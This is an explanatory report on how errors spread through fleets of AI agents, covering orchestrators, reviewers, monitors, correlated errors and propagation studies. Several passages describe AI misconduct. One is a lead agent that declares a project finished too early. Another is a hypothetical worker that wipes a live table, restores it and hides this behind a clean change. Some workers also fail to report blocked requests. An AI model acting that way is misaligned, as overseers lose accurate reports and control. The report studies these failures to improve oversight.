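# How failures spread when AI supervisors manage fleets of AI workers

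## The parts of an AI fleet and the ways it can fail

An AI fleet is a group of AI agents that work under common supervision, usually by other AI agents. An agent here is a large language model (the kind of system behind ChatGPT and Claude) that works towards a goal over many steps, using tools such as web search, files or a command-line terminal. Companies and laboratories build fleets when a job is too big for one model's working memory, or when they want it done sooner. They have models direct and check the work because people cannot keep up. Davenport (2026), in *It's the Agents, Stupid!*, guesses that people can keep track of perhaps fewer than ten agents, and would outlaw large swarms for that reason. Several large operators have instead added AI supervisors.

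Testing each agent separately does not show whether the fleet is reliable. Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2025) write in *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* that "a collection of safe agents does not guarantee a safe collection of agents." Mistakes can spread from one agent to another, and agents built on the same model can make the same mistake without any contact.

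In a hypothetical example, a company runs 100 services, including billing, payroll and bookings. Each stores dates as text such as 03/04/2026, and the company wants them all in one unambiguous format, 2026-04-03. An AI agent called the orchestrator assigns the job to 100 workers, one per service. A reviewer accepts or rejects each change, and a monitor watches what the workers do on the company's machines.

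Spotify already does similar jobs. Its *Coding Is No Longer the Constraint* reports that the company's latest Java migration across its backend services took three days, work that once kept hundreds of teams busy for weeks or months. Spotify's agents only rewrite the code, while human engineers choose the targets and follow progress with a conventional program. The invented company goes further by letting a model run the operation.

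### What each agent receives, does and passes on

The orchestrator works from a goal given by a person and whatever it can look up about the company's code. It splits the goal into tasks, writes an instruction for each worker and puts the results together. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) lists what the system's designer has to decide about this role: how the orchestrator combines the workers' outputs, whether it may overrule them, whether memory carries over between rounds, and when the work stops.

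A worker receives one task, permission to use certain tools, and usually a private copy of the code. In a fleet of 100, it may have no information about the other 99. *Towards self-driving codebases*, by Wilson Lin, an engineer at the coding-tool company Cursor, describes a design of this kind. In the final version of the design, workers don't communicate with anyone while they work. When they finish, each writes a single handoff note covering what it did and any concerns, surprises and departures from the plan.

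The reviewer receives a finished piece of work and returns a verdict. How much else it should see is an open question. Lin's *Agent swarms and the new model economics* reports that Cursor's engineers tried reviewers with the worker's full transcript, reviewers with only its output, and reviewers with only the codebase. None of these caught everything, but reviewers with different information caught more between them. Withholding information from a reviewer can also help. Wroblewski's *Crazy Agent Scale* (2026) reports one developer's observation that code reviewers who never saw the original discussion regularly spot an option the first agent had not considered. At Spotify, conventional programs check that the code is formatted correctly, builds and passes its tests before an AI reviewer sees it. The AI reviewer then vetoes about a quarter of the proposed changes, according to ZenML's *Building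 Reliable Background Coding Agents with Verification Loops* (2025), a summary of Spotify's own account.

A monitor checks the other agents' commands, file accesses and messages while they work, and it raises an alarm or blocks an action. It can catch problems that a reviewer would miss. For example, a worker in the date example could wipe a live customer table, restore it from a backup and then hand in a flawless change, leaving the reviewer nothing to object to. But a monitor might not notice that a worker using only permitted commands was swapping days and months.

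Real systems merge these roles, split them or drop them. Cursor once had a single lead agent that planned, assigned tasks, checked on workers, reviewed code and merged the results. The agent stopped launching workers, did their work itself and declared the project finished too early. The engineers concluded that it had too many jobs at once. They had also tried an integrator, a central quality-control agent that all work had to pass through. It became a bottleneck for hundreds of workers, so they removed it.

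### What travels down, up and sideways

The orchestrator passes instructions and permissions down to the workers. A worker that communicates with no one else gets nearly all its information about the job this way, so leaving out a line can do a lot of damage.

Workers send results and summaries up to the orchestrator. An orchestrator with 100 workers normally reads 100 short reports, not 100 traces (full records of the messages and actions in a run). If the payroll worker guessed at the meaning of an old date and did not mention it, the orchestrator cannot tell that guess from a fact. Kim and colleagues treat this as a basic drawback of dividing the work, because a single agent keeps its whole history in one place, while a group has to condense its history into messages and loses some of it.

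Workers pass information to one another through messages and shared files. In Cursor's first multi-agent design, agents of equal rank recorded what they were working on in a single shared file. They held the lock on the file too long or failed to release it, and 20 agents slowed to the pace of one to three. The company's newer system uses shared files more carefully. Agents record design decisions in shared documents and maintain a short "Field Guide" of useful knowledge, whose index the software inserts into every agent's context at the start. Lin calls the early results promising. The guide saves later agents from rediscovering what earlier ones learned, but a mistaken entry would also reach every new agent.

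### Four ways to connect the agents

Kim and colleagues compare four arrangements, and the date example fits each of them.

In the *independent* arrangement, the workers never communicate with each other. Each converts its service, and a simple program gathers the 100 results without comparing them. In the *centralised* arrangement, every worker communicates only with the orchestrator. The orchestrator can compare results and send work back, but the whole fleet depends on it. Cursor's system is similar but has more levels. A planner whose share of the work is too large appoints planners below it, and those can do the same.

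The *decentralised* arrangement has no orchestrator. The agents discuss the problem in rounds until they agree, and each can read what every other agent writes. A group of 100 agents has 4,950 pairs, so full discussion suits small groups better. A *hybrid* keeps the orchestrator and adds a few direct links between workers. For example, the billing and payroll workers could share findings because their services exchange dates.

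Kim and colleagues measured how much work coordination adds compared with the same model doing the whole task alone. The increase was 58% for independent workers, 263% for peers in discussion, 285% with a central orchestrator and 515% for the hybrid. Whether the extra work improved results depended on the task. On financial analysis, where several agents can search different sources at once, the arrangement with a central orchestrator scored 80.8% better than the lone agent. On planning tasks in the game Minecraft, where each step depends on the one before, all four arrangements did worse than the lone agent, by 39% to 70%. The models date from 2025 or earlier, so the exact figures have probably shifted, but the difference between divisible and sequential tasks seems likely to last.

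### How large fleets are in late 2026

The largest run that an operator has described in any detail is OpenAI's. The company's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026), published on September 8, presented a proof that the equations for fluid motion can break down in finite time, which settled a famous open problem. The group that found the proof had about 10,000 agents working at the same time and finished about 88 hours after the first agents started. Work on this problem took 2.7 million messages, or eight to nine every second. OpenAI executives put the cost in the "millions of dollars", according to Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026).

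The run resembles a hybrid. Agents could talk only within their own group, and the researchers used Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, to collect the most useful insights from each group and pass them on to others. Both right and wrong ideas could therefore spread between groups. All the agents ran on the same internal model, which OpenAI replaced with a further trained version during the run. The researchers kept shared mistakes out of the final proof by having it translated into the language of Lean, a program that verifies mathematical arguments step by step, but few business tasks have a check that strict.

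Software fleets are smaller but produce many code changes. Lin told the programmer Simon Willison that Cursor's attempt to build a web browser in early 2026 ran about 2,000 agents at once at its peak. That system reached about 1,000 commits (saved changes to the code) per hour, and by July its successor was peaking at around 1,000 per second. InfoQ's *QCon London 2026* (2026) reports that agents at Spotify get 1,000 changes into the company's code every ten days.

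These famous runs are extreme cases. The Decoder's *Cursor's agent swarm suggests cheaper models can handle most coding* compares them with a study from late 2025, in which 68% of agents in production use took at most ten steps before a person stepped in. That figure is a year old and the field changes quickly, so it may be out of date.

### Fault, error and failure

Engineers who study dependable computer systems distinguish three things that people often call mistakes. A *fault* is the cause, an *error* is the wrong state it produces inside the system, and a *failure* is a wrong result that leaves the system.

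Suppose the orchestrator's instruction does not mention that the company writes the day before the month. That omission is a fault, but it may do no harm for a long time, because a date such as 25/12/2026 has only one possible reading. Then the billing worker reads 03/04/2026, which means 3 April, and converts it to 4 March. The worker's copy of the service now contains an error. If the reviewer rejects the change, nobody outside the fleet notices. If the reviewer accepts it, the fleet fails when a customer receives an invoice with the wrong date.

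Whether a mistake counts as a failure depends on where one draws the system's boundary. When the billing worker hands in the wrong change, the worker has failed, but for the fleet as a whole the change is still an error that can be caught. One agent's failure is also a fault in the next agent's input. If the billing worker wrongly reports that the old dates put the month first, and an orchestrator repeats this to other workers, the sequence of fault, error and failure starts again.

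Faults turn up in every part of these systems. *Getting Up to Speed on Multi-Agent Systems* (Meiklejohn, 2026) describes a study that classified the problems in about 1,600 traces from seven multi-agent frameworks. The shares it lists add up to about 44% for problems in the design of the system, such as agents that repeated steps or did not recognise when to stop. About 32% of the problems arose between agents. The remaining 24% were in verification, which is meant to catch the other problems, and where agents stopped too early, skipped the check or got it wrong. The study is from 2025, so the proportions may well differ today.

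### Errors passed along and errors made in common

Now suppose a large share of the 100 services end up with days and months reversed. This could happen in two quite different ways.

The workers may have passed the error along. For example, the bookings worker misreads a date and writes in a shared file that the old format puts the month first. Forty other workers read the note and follow it. Reid and colleagues call this a cascading reliability failure, and later sections call the process *error propagation*. The company can interrupt the spread by having someone check the note before others use it or by limiting who reads it. It can also follow the traces back to the bookings worker and redo everything that relied on its claim.

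Or the workers may have made the same error independently, with no shared file and no communication. All 100 are copies of one model, and that model tends to read 03/04 in the American way. Reid and colleagues call this monoculture collapse. Cutting links between workers would not help, because there are none, and searching the traces would not reveal a worker that started the error. The company needs a check that does not share the habit, such as a different model, a test with dates whose meaning is certain, or a question to the billing department. A reviewer that runs on the workers' model may well read the date in the American way too. Such *correlated errors*, which two agents make on the same cases more often than chance would produce, weaken supervision as well as work.

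Tests on single workers can miss the danger of many workers failing at once. Suppose 100 workers each have a 2% chance of getting their service wrong. If they err independently, two services go wrong on average, and the chance that more than ten do is below one in 100,000. If a shared habit makes them all succeed or fail together, the average is still two, but there is a 98% chance that no services go wrong and a 2% chance that all 100 do. A test of a single worker's error rate gives the same result in both cases.

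Workers can also share a cause of failure outside the model. If all 100 depend on one cloud service, an outage stops them together, however varied their models are. The two routes often combine. When the orchestrator leaves the day-first rule out of its instructions, the omission reaches every worker, and their shared habit leads all 100 to fill the gap in the same way. Using a different model for half of the workers might then save some of the services, but it would do little against the note in the shared file, because a different model can also read and follow the note.

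## How an error passes from one agent to the next

A wrong note in a shared file does damage only if the agents that read it rely on it, and sometimes they correct it instead. In *Estimation of Propagated Risk in LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems*, Ganguly, Chattopadhyay and colleagues (2026) describe three ways an agent can respond to what it is sent. It can adopt an error, correct it, or replace a right answer with a wrong one. Whether errors build up or die out depends on how often each happens.

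### Chains with and without repair

The simplest case is a chain, where each agent works on what the previous one handed over. Suppose the invented company wants a guide to the date formats in its services, and 20 agents revise the same draft in turn. At each step there is a 2% chance that the agent makes the guide wrong. If no agent ever repairs an error, the guide is right only when all 20 steps go well. The chance of that is 0.98 multiplied by itself 20 times, or 67%, so the guide ends up wrong 33% of the time. In general, if *p* is the chance of a new error at each step, the chance of an error after *n* steps is

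1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

The chance that a chain goes wrong keeps rising as the chain gets longer, and after 100 steps it is 87%. Even with one error per million steps, a chain of a million steps would go wrong 63% of the time.

Now suppose that an agent that receives a wrong draft has a 20% chance of putting it right. Call this repair probability *r*, and let *e* be the chance that the draft is wrong before a given step. After the step, the draft is wrong either because it was wrong already and the agent did not repair it, or because it was right and the agent spoiled it:

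new *e* = *e*(1 − *r*) + (1 − *e*)*p*

The error rate *e* stops changing when repairs and new errors balance, so that *er* = (1 − *e*)*p*, where *r* is the chance that a step repairs an existing error and *p* is the chance that it introduces a new one. Solving for *e* gives *p*/(*p* + *r*). With *p* = 0.02 and *r* = 0.2, this is about 9%. The error rate gets close to that level in about ten steps and stays there however long the chain is.

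The final level depends only on the ratio of *p* to *r*. Halving the rate of new errors or doubling the repair rate would bring that level down to just under 5%. Repair therefore matters as much as accuracy, at least in a long chain. *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (2025) applies this idea by having several model outputs vote on each small step, whereas most earlier systems voted only on large pieces of work, such as complete programs.

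The same formula shows when an extra agent does harm. If the draft is wrong more than 9% of the time, another step with these rates improves it on average. If the draft is wrong only 5% of the time, another step raises that to 5.9%, because there are so few errors to repair that the step spoils more drafts than it fixes. *When Should LLMs Trust Their Own Revisions?* (2026) calls this a base-rate effect and notes that it is strongest for models that already answer most questions correctly. Reitich (2026) calculates the break-even point in *Correction and Corruption*. When 75% of answers are right to begin with, the repair rate has to be three times the spoiling rate. At 95%, it has to be 19 times as high.

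Real rates may vary along a chain. *A Probabilistic Inference Scaling Theory for LLM Self-Correction* (2025) uses an equivalent formula for one model that repeatedly revises its own answers. With the small model Llama3-8B-Instruct, the chances of keeping a right answer and of fixing a wrong one stayed nearly constant from round to round. This supports the formula somewhat, but a chain in which one model repeats the same task is much more uniform than one in which a researcher, an analyst and a writer work in turn.

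### What happens at a single handoff

Reitich measured both rates on 500 arithmetic problems, using two small open models. Llama 3.2 solved the problems alone, then again after reading Mistral's worked solutions. It repaired 32 of its 81 wrong answers but spoiled 114 of its 419 right ones, so its accuracy fell from 83.8% to 67.4%. With the roles swapped, Mistral repaired 263 of its 327 wrong answers and spoiled only 10 of its 173 right ones, so its accuracy rose from 34.6% to 85.2%.

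So *p* and *r* depend on the task, who sends the message and what else the receiver reads, as well as on the model. In another of Reitich's experiments, a model revised 357 programs that already passed their tests, and it broke 28 of them. When it also had supporting material from another model, it broke 100.

A receiver may copy an error even when it has the evidence to reject it. *When Upstream Messages Override Correct Answers* (Gong, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gave receivers their own evidence, such as passages of text or the layout of a database, and compared their answers with and without a message from another agent. The receivers abandoned 297 (11%) of the 2,667 answers they could get right on their own. In the worst combination of model and task, the figure was 32%. In 77 of the 82 reversals that the researchers examined closely, the receiver had switched to the same wrong answer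 that was in the message.

Two obvious precautions made little difference. On the task with enough data to tell, receivers were just as likely to go wrong when the message was labelled as unverified tool output as when it was labelled as a teammate's work. Letting them answer before they saw the message did not protect them either. But cutting off communication would also cause errors, since removing the message lowered accuracy by 21 to 25 points when the sender was right.

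Repairing an error is hard because the receiving agent has to reject the wrong answer and also find the right one. In *Detection Without Correction*, Nilayam, Ramanna and Tumbade (2026) studied agents that debated difficult questions or reviewed their own answers. When an agent changed an answer, the new answer was wrong 53% to 94% of the time, depending on the model and task. In debates, agents changed between about 1% and 21% of their answers.

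These figures can make revision look worse than it is. Nearly all the changed answers were already wrong, so replacing them with other wrong answers did not lower accuracy. On competition mathematics, 84% of GPT-4.1's changes in debate led to a wrong answer, yet debate still raised its accuracy from 37% to 45%. But frequent changes can obscure how rarely agents repair errors. Suppose agents in the 20-step chain changed a fifth of the wrong drafts they received, but only a fifth of those changes were right. The repair rate would then be 4%, and the chain's error rate would approach 33% instead of 9%.

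Most of these experiments used models well behind the best of late 2026, and newer ones probably make fewer errors and repair more. Gong and colleagues found that more accurate senders led to fewer reversals, but receivers still gave up some right answers when those senders were wrong.

Records of longer runs also show agents repairing many errors. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) traced failures to their causes and compared the results with existing labels. Where it placed the cause later than the label did, the labelled step was usually a real error that the agents had repaired, and a different error had led to the failure. In 34 runs, a second, unrelated fault also contributed. The chain formula leaves this out because it treats the work as simply right or wrong, while a draft can contain several errors and can still fail after one is repaired.

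### Predicting how far an error travels

Fleets also have branches, where several agents read the same output or one agent combines the work of many. To measure how an error spreads through such a system, researchers can run the same task twice, once normally and once with a planted error. *Measuring What Tool-Using LLM Agents Actually Do* (2026) did this by changing one argument in an agent's call to a tool, such as a value it was looking up. Of 516 tasks that agents got right in the normal run, 286 went wrong in the run with the planted error. In more than half of those cases, the agent never repeated the call with the correct argument. But two runs can also differ by chance, and 47 tasks went wrong only in the normal run.

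In *From Local Errors to System Failures*, Yu, Lu and colleagues (2026) use such pairs in a four-step method to predict how much a planted error will change a fleet's final answer.

1. They run each question with and without the planted error, keeping the model, instructions and workflow the same.
2. An AI observer compares the two runs at every agent. It scores, from 0 to 1, how much the agent's input differs between the runs and how much its output differs. There are separate scores for factual errors, unsupported claims, departures from the sources and irrelevance to the task.
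3. The researchers fit two maps for each agent. An input map estimates how changes in the original material and in other agents' outputs affect what this agent reads. A response map estimates how changes in what it reads affect what it writes.
4. They combine the maps in the order in which the agents work, using each predicted output to predict the next agent's input.

Each map is a matrix, or table, of non-negative numbers. If **f** lists the changes that reach an agent from outside, the agent's input changes by *A***f** and its output by *MA***f**, where *A* is the input map and *M* is the response map. The researchers fit both maps using a form of linear regression that penalises large numbers. A matrix can represent one kind of problem leading to another, such as a false fact causing an agent to make an unsupported claim.

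An example with only one kind of error shows how the maps combine. Suppose a planted error changes the billing worker's input by 1.0. The worker's response map is 0.5, so its output changes by 0.5. The orchestrator's input map for this worker is 0.8, so the input it reads changes by 0.4. If the orchestrator's response map is also 0.5, the final answer changes by 0.2. If the payroll worker has the same maps and receives the same error, it adds another 0.2, for a total of 0.4. The full model multiplies along every route from the planted error to the final answer, then adds the results.

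The main tests used questions that require facts from several Wikipedia articles. Yu and colleagues ran three Qwen language models, with 9 billion to 122 billion parameters, in six workflows: a sequence, parallel voting, a debate, a hierarchy, a feedback loop and a mesh of connected agents. They then checked whether their model of how errors spread could rank conditions by how strongly the planted error affected the final answer. The average rank correlation was 0.84, where 1 would be a perfect ranking. A regression from the planted error to the final answer, which ignores the agents in between, had a correlation of 0.47.

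Following the error from agent to agent therefore helps a good deal with ranking but much less with predicting the size of the change, where the average miss fell only from about 0.25 to 0.23. The gap was similar on the researchers' benchmark, ErrPropBench-10, which has 1,500 questions from ten settings, including DNA, blockchain and Roman history. The rank correlation there averaged 0.81, but the average miss ranged from 0.02 to 0.49. A company could use such a model to decide which part of its fleet to examine first, but could not rely on it to predict how often the fleet will fail.

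Ganguly and colleagues also found a small benefit in tracking risk across the whole chain of agents. After each run, they estimated how likely the final answer was to be wrong. In chains of four small Qwen agents, taking the earlier agents' risk into account raised the chance of ranking a wrong answer as riskier than a right one from 63% to 66%. They expect a smaller gain when specialists report directly to the final agent.

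### The limits of a linear model

In the model of Yu and colleagues, doubling a planted error always doubles its predicted effect, but agents often don't behave that way. An invoice dated 2062 is a bigger error than one dated a month late, but a reviewer is far more likely to notice it. Voting isn't linear either, since one wrong vote out of five doesn't change the result but three do. The model also doesn't account for new errors that agents make on their own, since it predicts no change when nobody plants an error.

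The scores come from an AI observer, which adds further uncertainty. The researchers compared possible observers with a combined reference from GPT-5.6 and Claude Opus 4.8 and chose DeepSeek-v4-Pro, which agreed well with the reference on factual errors (0.87 out of 1) and less well on unsupported claims (0.60). But the predictions behind the 0.84 figure used an older scoring method, whose observer received information about the planted error and an instruction not to treat it as evidence. That information may still have influenced the scores, and the later comparison does not show whether it did.

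A repair experiment gives more practical evidence because it measured the accuracy of final answers. The researchers disabled the work of one or two agents in a workflow, which reduced accuracy from about 32% to 17%. They then compared ways of choosing one agent to restore to its original instructions. Choosing the agent whose decline exceeded what its upstream agents could explain brought accuracy back to 31%. This worked better than choosing at random or picking the last agent or the one whose output had changed most. However, the disabled agents produced obvious placeholders instead of plausible mistakes, and the method used a separate set of fitted weights. The result therefore supports allowing for inherited errors more strongly than it supports the particular maps behind the predictions.

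### Errors in shared input

Where the error entered made the largest difference in Yu and colleagues' experiments. When they planted a factual error in the input that the agents shared, accuracy fell by 16 to 27 points on average, depending on the model, but it fell by only about 2 to 4 points when they planted the error in a single agent's input.

When only one agent has the wrong version of a fact, the others can probably still supply the right one. But if the error is in an input they all share, such as the orchestrator's instructions to its workers, they may all start from the same false fact and have nothing to compare it with.

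Even the largest Qwen model, which had the highest accuracy in every workflow before the researchers planted errors, lost 21 to 33 percentage points when the error was in the shared input. The loss also depended on how the agents were arranged. The 14-billion-parameter model's accuracy fell from 38% to 8% in the mesh, but only from 34% to 28% in the feedback loop. The questions were fairly hard for the models, so the exact losses may be different for work that a fleet normally gets right.

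### How errors become harder to recognise

An error can also change form as agents use it. Suppose the billing worker reads 3 April as 4 March. The next agent calculates that a payment is 30 days later than it is. A third agent, writing a report for managers, concludes that customers have become slower to pay. The original date may not appear in the report. A reviewer who reads only the report could find it clear and consistent, because the conclusion follows from the wrong figure.

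*The Hallucination Snowball* (Singh and Pawar, 2026) tested how errors pass between agents that produce financial reports. A researcher agent extracted figures from company filings, an analyst calculated changes and ratios, a writer turned them into prose, and a reviewer checked the text for consistency. Each agent saw only the previous agent's output. In one example, the researcher's output gave Boeing's cost of goods sold as $71.2 billion instead of $63.1 billion. The analyst calculated an 8.3% increase from the wrong figure, the writer attributed the increase to supply chain disruption, and the reviewer approved the report.

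Researchers planted 346 such errors right after the first agent, mostly by changing amounts by 15% to 40%. Two checkers then looked for them at every stage. GPT-4o had no access to the filings, so it judged whether a claim looked suspicious. A conventional program compared the numbers with reference figures.

| Output checked | Typical form of the error | Found by GPT-4o | Found by the program |
|---|---|---|---|
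| Researcher | Raw figure | 72% | 92% |
| Analyst | Derived figure | 60% | 73% |
| Writer | Prose | 53% | 65% |
| Reviewer | Approved prose | 51% | 67% |

At least one of the two checkers could detect every planted error at some stage, but 24% of the errors escaped both checkers in the final report. Most of the drop in detection came when the agents calculated with the figures and turned them into prose, and the reviewer's edits had little effect.

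A more capable checker found more of the errors, but not all of them. At the first stage, Qwen3.5-397B found 87%, compared with 51% for Llama 3 70B. Wrong percentages were easier to spot than wrong dollar amounts, presumably because a checker can recognize an implausible percentage without any sources, while a cost that is 13% too high can look normal for a large company.

Singh and Pawar also put a number-checking program at each handoff. They report that 24.6% of the errors escaped it at the first handoff, 48.3% at the second and 89.3% at the third. These percentages make the decline in detection look much steeper than it was, because each is a share of all 346 planted errors, including those that earlier checks had already helped to remove. By the third handoff, only about a quarter of the errors were still in the text. Of the errors still present at each handoff, the program missed roughly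 22%, 26% and 57%.

Checking at every handoff nevertheless worked well. Without any checks, 60.7% of the planted errors survived into the final report. With a check at every handoff, 16.2% survived, and the first check accounted for most of the drop. A single check at the end left 58.4%, but no agent came after it to correct the errors it flagged. The program in the table could still find two-thirds of the errors in finished reports, so an end check that sent work back for correction might do considerably better.

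Early checks also had a drawback. In about a third of the cases where they caught a wrong figure, the next agent left it out without putting in the right one. This lowered the reports' consistency scores, but 69% of the reports were free of planted errors, compared with 20% when the only check came at the end.

### Do errors grow or fade?

*Hallucination Cascade* (Jamshidi, Moradi Dakhel and colleagues, 2026) found that errors faded rather than snowballed. The researchers ran 500 chains of two or three agents on ten topics, from photosynthesis to the Roman Empire. Every agent saw the original question and all the earlier answers. The researchers split each answer into separate claims and used reference facts and an AI judge to score how poorly the evidence supported them. In the chains of three, the average score fell from 0.422 for the first agent to 0.272 for the last, where lower is better.

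The researchers also followed individual claims from one agent to the next. Agents corrected about 35% of the claims and brought another 19% closer to the facts. About 21% stayed wrong and 7% became worse. Agents deleted 11%, and introduced errors into or needlessly removed another 4% that had been right. The rest changed meaning in some other way.

Part of the improvement therefore came from saying less. Agreement with the reference facts fell slightly, from 0.789 to 0.769. An answer with fewer doubtful claims can be safer for a reader, but it can also leave out something the next agent needs.

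The order of the models explains another part of the drop. The averages for each model show that GPT-5.3 always went first in the main runs, and that LLaMA-3-70B always went last in the chains of three. When the researchers varied the order, chains ending with LLaMA finished at 0.263 and 0.271, while those ending with GPT-5.3 finished at 0.326 and 0.338. All four are still below GPT-5.3's average of 0.418 when it went first. So some of the drop seems to be real, but the fall from 0.422 to 0.272 does not isolate the effect of adding a second and third reader.

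The two studies disagree less than their titles suggest. Even without any checks, nearly 40% of the errors that Singh and Pawar planted were gone by the final report, though the ones that remained had become harder to find. Singh and Pawar's agents also saw only the previous output, while Jamshidi and colleagues' agents could go back to the question and every earlier answer, which probably made it easier to notice when a claim had changed.

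The starting error rate also matters. In the chain formula, the error rate falls if it starts above *p*/(*p* + *r*) and rises if it starts below. An experiment that plants an error in every run starts at 100%, so it is almost certain to find that some errors disappear. A company whose first worker is nearly always right starts near zero and could see its error rate rise, even if its agents repair errors just as often. To find out whether the rate rises or falls in its own fleet, the company would have to count both the right answers its agents spoil and the wrong ones they fix.

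A study of how errors spread has to count carefully, because a correct warning about an error can look like the error itself. *A Contradiction Judge Counted Reported Teammate Errors as Hallucinations* (Rodrigues, 2026) withdraws an earlier claim that errors spread when agents read all their teammates' messages. In the experiments, three agents planned a trip, and the booking agent's instructions named the wrong destination. An AI judge marked every statement that conflicted with the facts. Sharing all messages raised the error score from 0.289 to 0.554, which looked like strong evidence of spread, but the judge had also counted agents' reports of a teammate's error as errors.

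But the judge had also counted sentences in which the planner pointed out that the booking record had the wrong city. Rodrigues had three other AI judges separate what an agent asserted from what it reported as someone else's claim, and the increase disappeared. Of the 50 messages in which teammates could have repeated the wrong destination, none asserted it and 49 attributed it to another source. The agents had instructions to flag discrepancies, so other fleets may be less careful. With Llama models in the same roles, 2 of 40 messages adopted the wrong destination.

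## How an orchestrator's mistake reaches every worker

In the trip-planning experiment, the planner could point out the wrong destination because it also had the right one. When the orchestrator makes a mistake, workers often have nothing to check it against, because the orchestrator writes all their instructions.

### One cause or a hundred

A wrong instruction, like a habit that all the workers share, can make all 100 services in the date example fail together. Suppose the orchestrator has a 1% chance of telling every worker that the old dates put the month first, and the workers always obey and make no mistakes of their own. The table compares this with 100 workers who each have a separate 1% chance of getting their service wrong. A fleet with several levels falls in between. For example, ten planners could each instruct ten workers, and each planner could have a 1% chance of getting the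 rule wrong.

| Who makes the mistake | Average number of wrong services | Chance that any are wrong | Chance that ten or more are wrong | Chance that all 100 are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 separate workers | 1 | 63% | Under 1 in 10 million | Practically zero |
| Ten planners | 1 | 9.6% | 9.6% | Practically zero |
| One orchestrator | 1 | 1% | 1% | 1% |

Over 100 jobs of this size, the company should expect about 100 wrong changes in every case. Independent workers would scatter them over about 63 jobs, usually one or two at a time. The orchestrator would, on average, produce them all in a single job. The company should prefer the scattered errors because they are easier to correct. Staff can fix one strange invoice by hand, but if billing, payroll and bookings all go wrong on the same day, they also lose the records they would normally use to work out the right dates.

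An orchestrator's mistake is in one respect easier to find than a single worker's, because it affects every service. Checking any one service against a date whose meaning is certain will reveal the wrong instruction. If one of 100 independent workers has gone wrong, checking one service at random finds the mistake only 1% of the time. The check must not rely on the orchestrator's instruction, though, because a reviewer with the same wrong rule would accept all 100 changes. Trying an instruction on a few services first, which a later section covers, works because the mistake would show up in any of them.

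The calculation assumes that workers follow a bad instruction, and they often do. Lin writes that Cursor's agents will follow instructions to the end, good or bad, and that a fleet's extra time and computing power amplify the effects of unclear ones. The first version of Cursor's browser had an architecture that could not grow into a full browser, and Lin blames the initial specification. The shared-input experiment by Yu and colleagues also fits, since a false fact did far more damage when every agent received it.

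### Instructions that workers can misread

Anthropic's *How we built our multi-agent research system*, published in June 2025, describes a product in which a lead agent splits a question among workers that search the web in parallel. At first the lead agent could send short instructions such as "research the semiconductor shortage". One worker looked into the car industry's 2021 chip crisis, while two others both investigated 2025 supply chains. The engineers then taught the lead agent to give each worker an objective, an output format, guidance on tools and sources, and clear limits on its task.

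Instructions like these are ordinary prose, so no program can easily check that they are complete. Conventional programs can exchange data in a fixed format, which lets the receiving program reject a message with an empty field. *SemaClaw* (2026), which describes a design for personal AI agents, notes that delegation in prose instead relies on the orchestrator to specify the task correctly. If the orchestrator forgets to tell the payroll worker which number is the day, the message is still readable.

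An orchestrator can also do harm by adding detail. In *Lost in Delegation*, Stojanovska, Kirsten and colleagues (2026) asked four models for simple facts, such as the release years of five books. Each model either searched the web itself or, as an orchestrator, delegated the searches to fresh copies of itself. One request included "The Night We Met", a 2026 novel by Abby Jimenez. GPT-5 asked its worker for the release year of Lord Huron's song of the same name. The worker gave the song's correct release year, 2015, but the original question was about the book.

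The request did not identify the titles as books, so GPT-5 had to guess what they were. It guessed well for older books, but when it delegated questions about books that came out after its training, only 4% to 6% of the descriptions it added ("film", "song" and so on) were right. A lone agent can make the same wrong guess, but it can correct it after seeing the search results. In this experiment the orchestrators could not search and received only the workers' final answers. One worker came across the right book three times in its search results, but it had instructions to look for a film. It guessed 1913, and the orchestrator accepted that answer.

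On facts from before the models' training cutoffs, lone agents and orchestrators that had to delegate were both right 77% of the time. On newer facts, lone agents scored 75%, orchestrators that had to delegate scored 66%, and orchestrators that could choose whether to delegate scored 64%. Individual results varied widely. GPT-5's accuracy on recent economic growth figures fell from 89% alone to 35% when it had to delegate, while in six of eight conditions the smallest model, a Qwen model with 30 billion parameters, did better when it had to delegate. The models date from 2025, and newer ones may guess less or ask more often.

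A bad instruction lasts longer if workers don't report the problems it causes. In one run, the orchestrator told a worker to get growth figures from the World Bank's website, which blocked the worker's request. The worker didn't report this, so the orchestrator kept sending requests that were blocked in the same way. When a website refused access to a page, agents working alone got about 73% of the affected items right, compared with 54% when the orchestrator had to delegate. Stojanovska and colleagues told workers to report such failures, but this helped only a little.

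### Requirements that never reach the workers

An instruction can be clear and correct and still leave out something the worker needs. *Multi-agent Autoformalization of Tensor Network Theory* (2026) describes a fleet that translates mathematics into a form a computer can check. Its workers cannot see the orchestrator's conversation, only the instructions, notes and files the orchestrator gives them. The orchestrator can attach a style guide, or a list of statements already known to be false, with counterexamples. Without that list, a worker could waste a lot of time trying to prove a false statement.

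Heng (2026), in *Global Coherence*, works out how far reasoning can make up for missing information. Suppose *k* situations look identical to an agent, and each needs a different action. Whatever method the agent uses, including random guessing, its chance of acting correctly is at most 1/*k* in at least one of those situations. The date 03/04/2026 could mean March 4 or April 3, so for a worker that sees only the date, *k* is 2. The worker can't find out which reading is right by thinking longer or by discussing it with 99 others who have seen only the same date.

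Heng tested this with a recent OpenAI model, gpt-6-sol. The model read a log of 60 changes to a shared setting and had to name the current version. It solved all 40 tasks when it could see the log's last event. When Heng hid that event, three answers were equally possible, and the model got between 12 and 17 right. Longer reasoning, a second agent that checked the answer and a vote over five attempts made no significant difference. The model solved all 40 again when given the missing fact or a tool to look it up. A worker in the date example might therefore recover from an incomplete instruction if it can search its service's records for a date such as 25/12/2026.

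The people who instruct a fleet leave things out too. Lin reports that Cursor's engineers asked for a browser built from scratch but did not list the outside software libraries the agents had to avoid. The agents used some of them, and a later run with an explicit list corrected this. The engineers also took for granted that the browser should be reasonably fast, but the agents balanced speed against other goals only after they received explicit instructions and enforced time limits. But Lin warns that a list of specific things to do makes a model concentrate on those and neglect the rest.

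### The same model alone and in an organisation

Ethical limits are among the requirements that can get lost when agents divide a task. Shen, Zhu and colleagues (2026) tested this in *AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents*, using 12 tasks in which a business goal conflicts with an ethical limit. Most of the researchers work at Anthropic. Their main comparison was between a single Claude Opus 4.1 agent and an organisation made up entirely of Claude Opus 4.1 agents.

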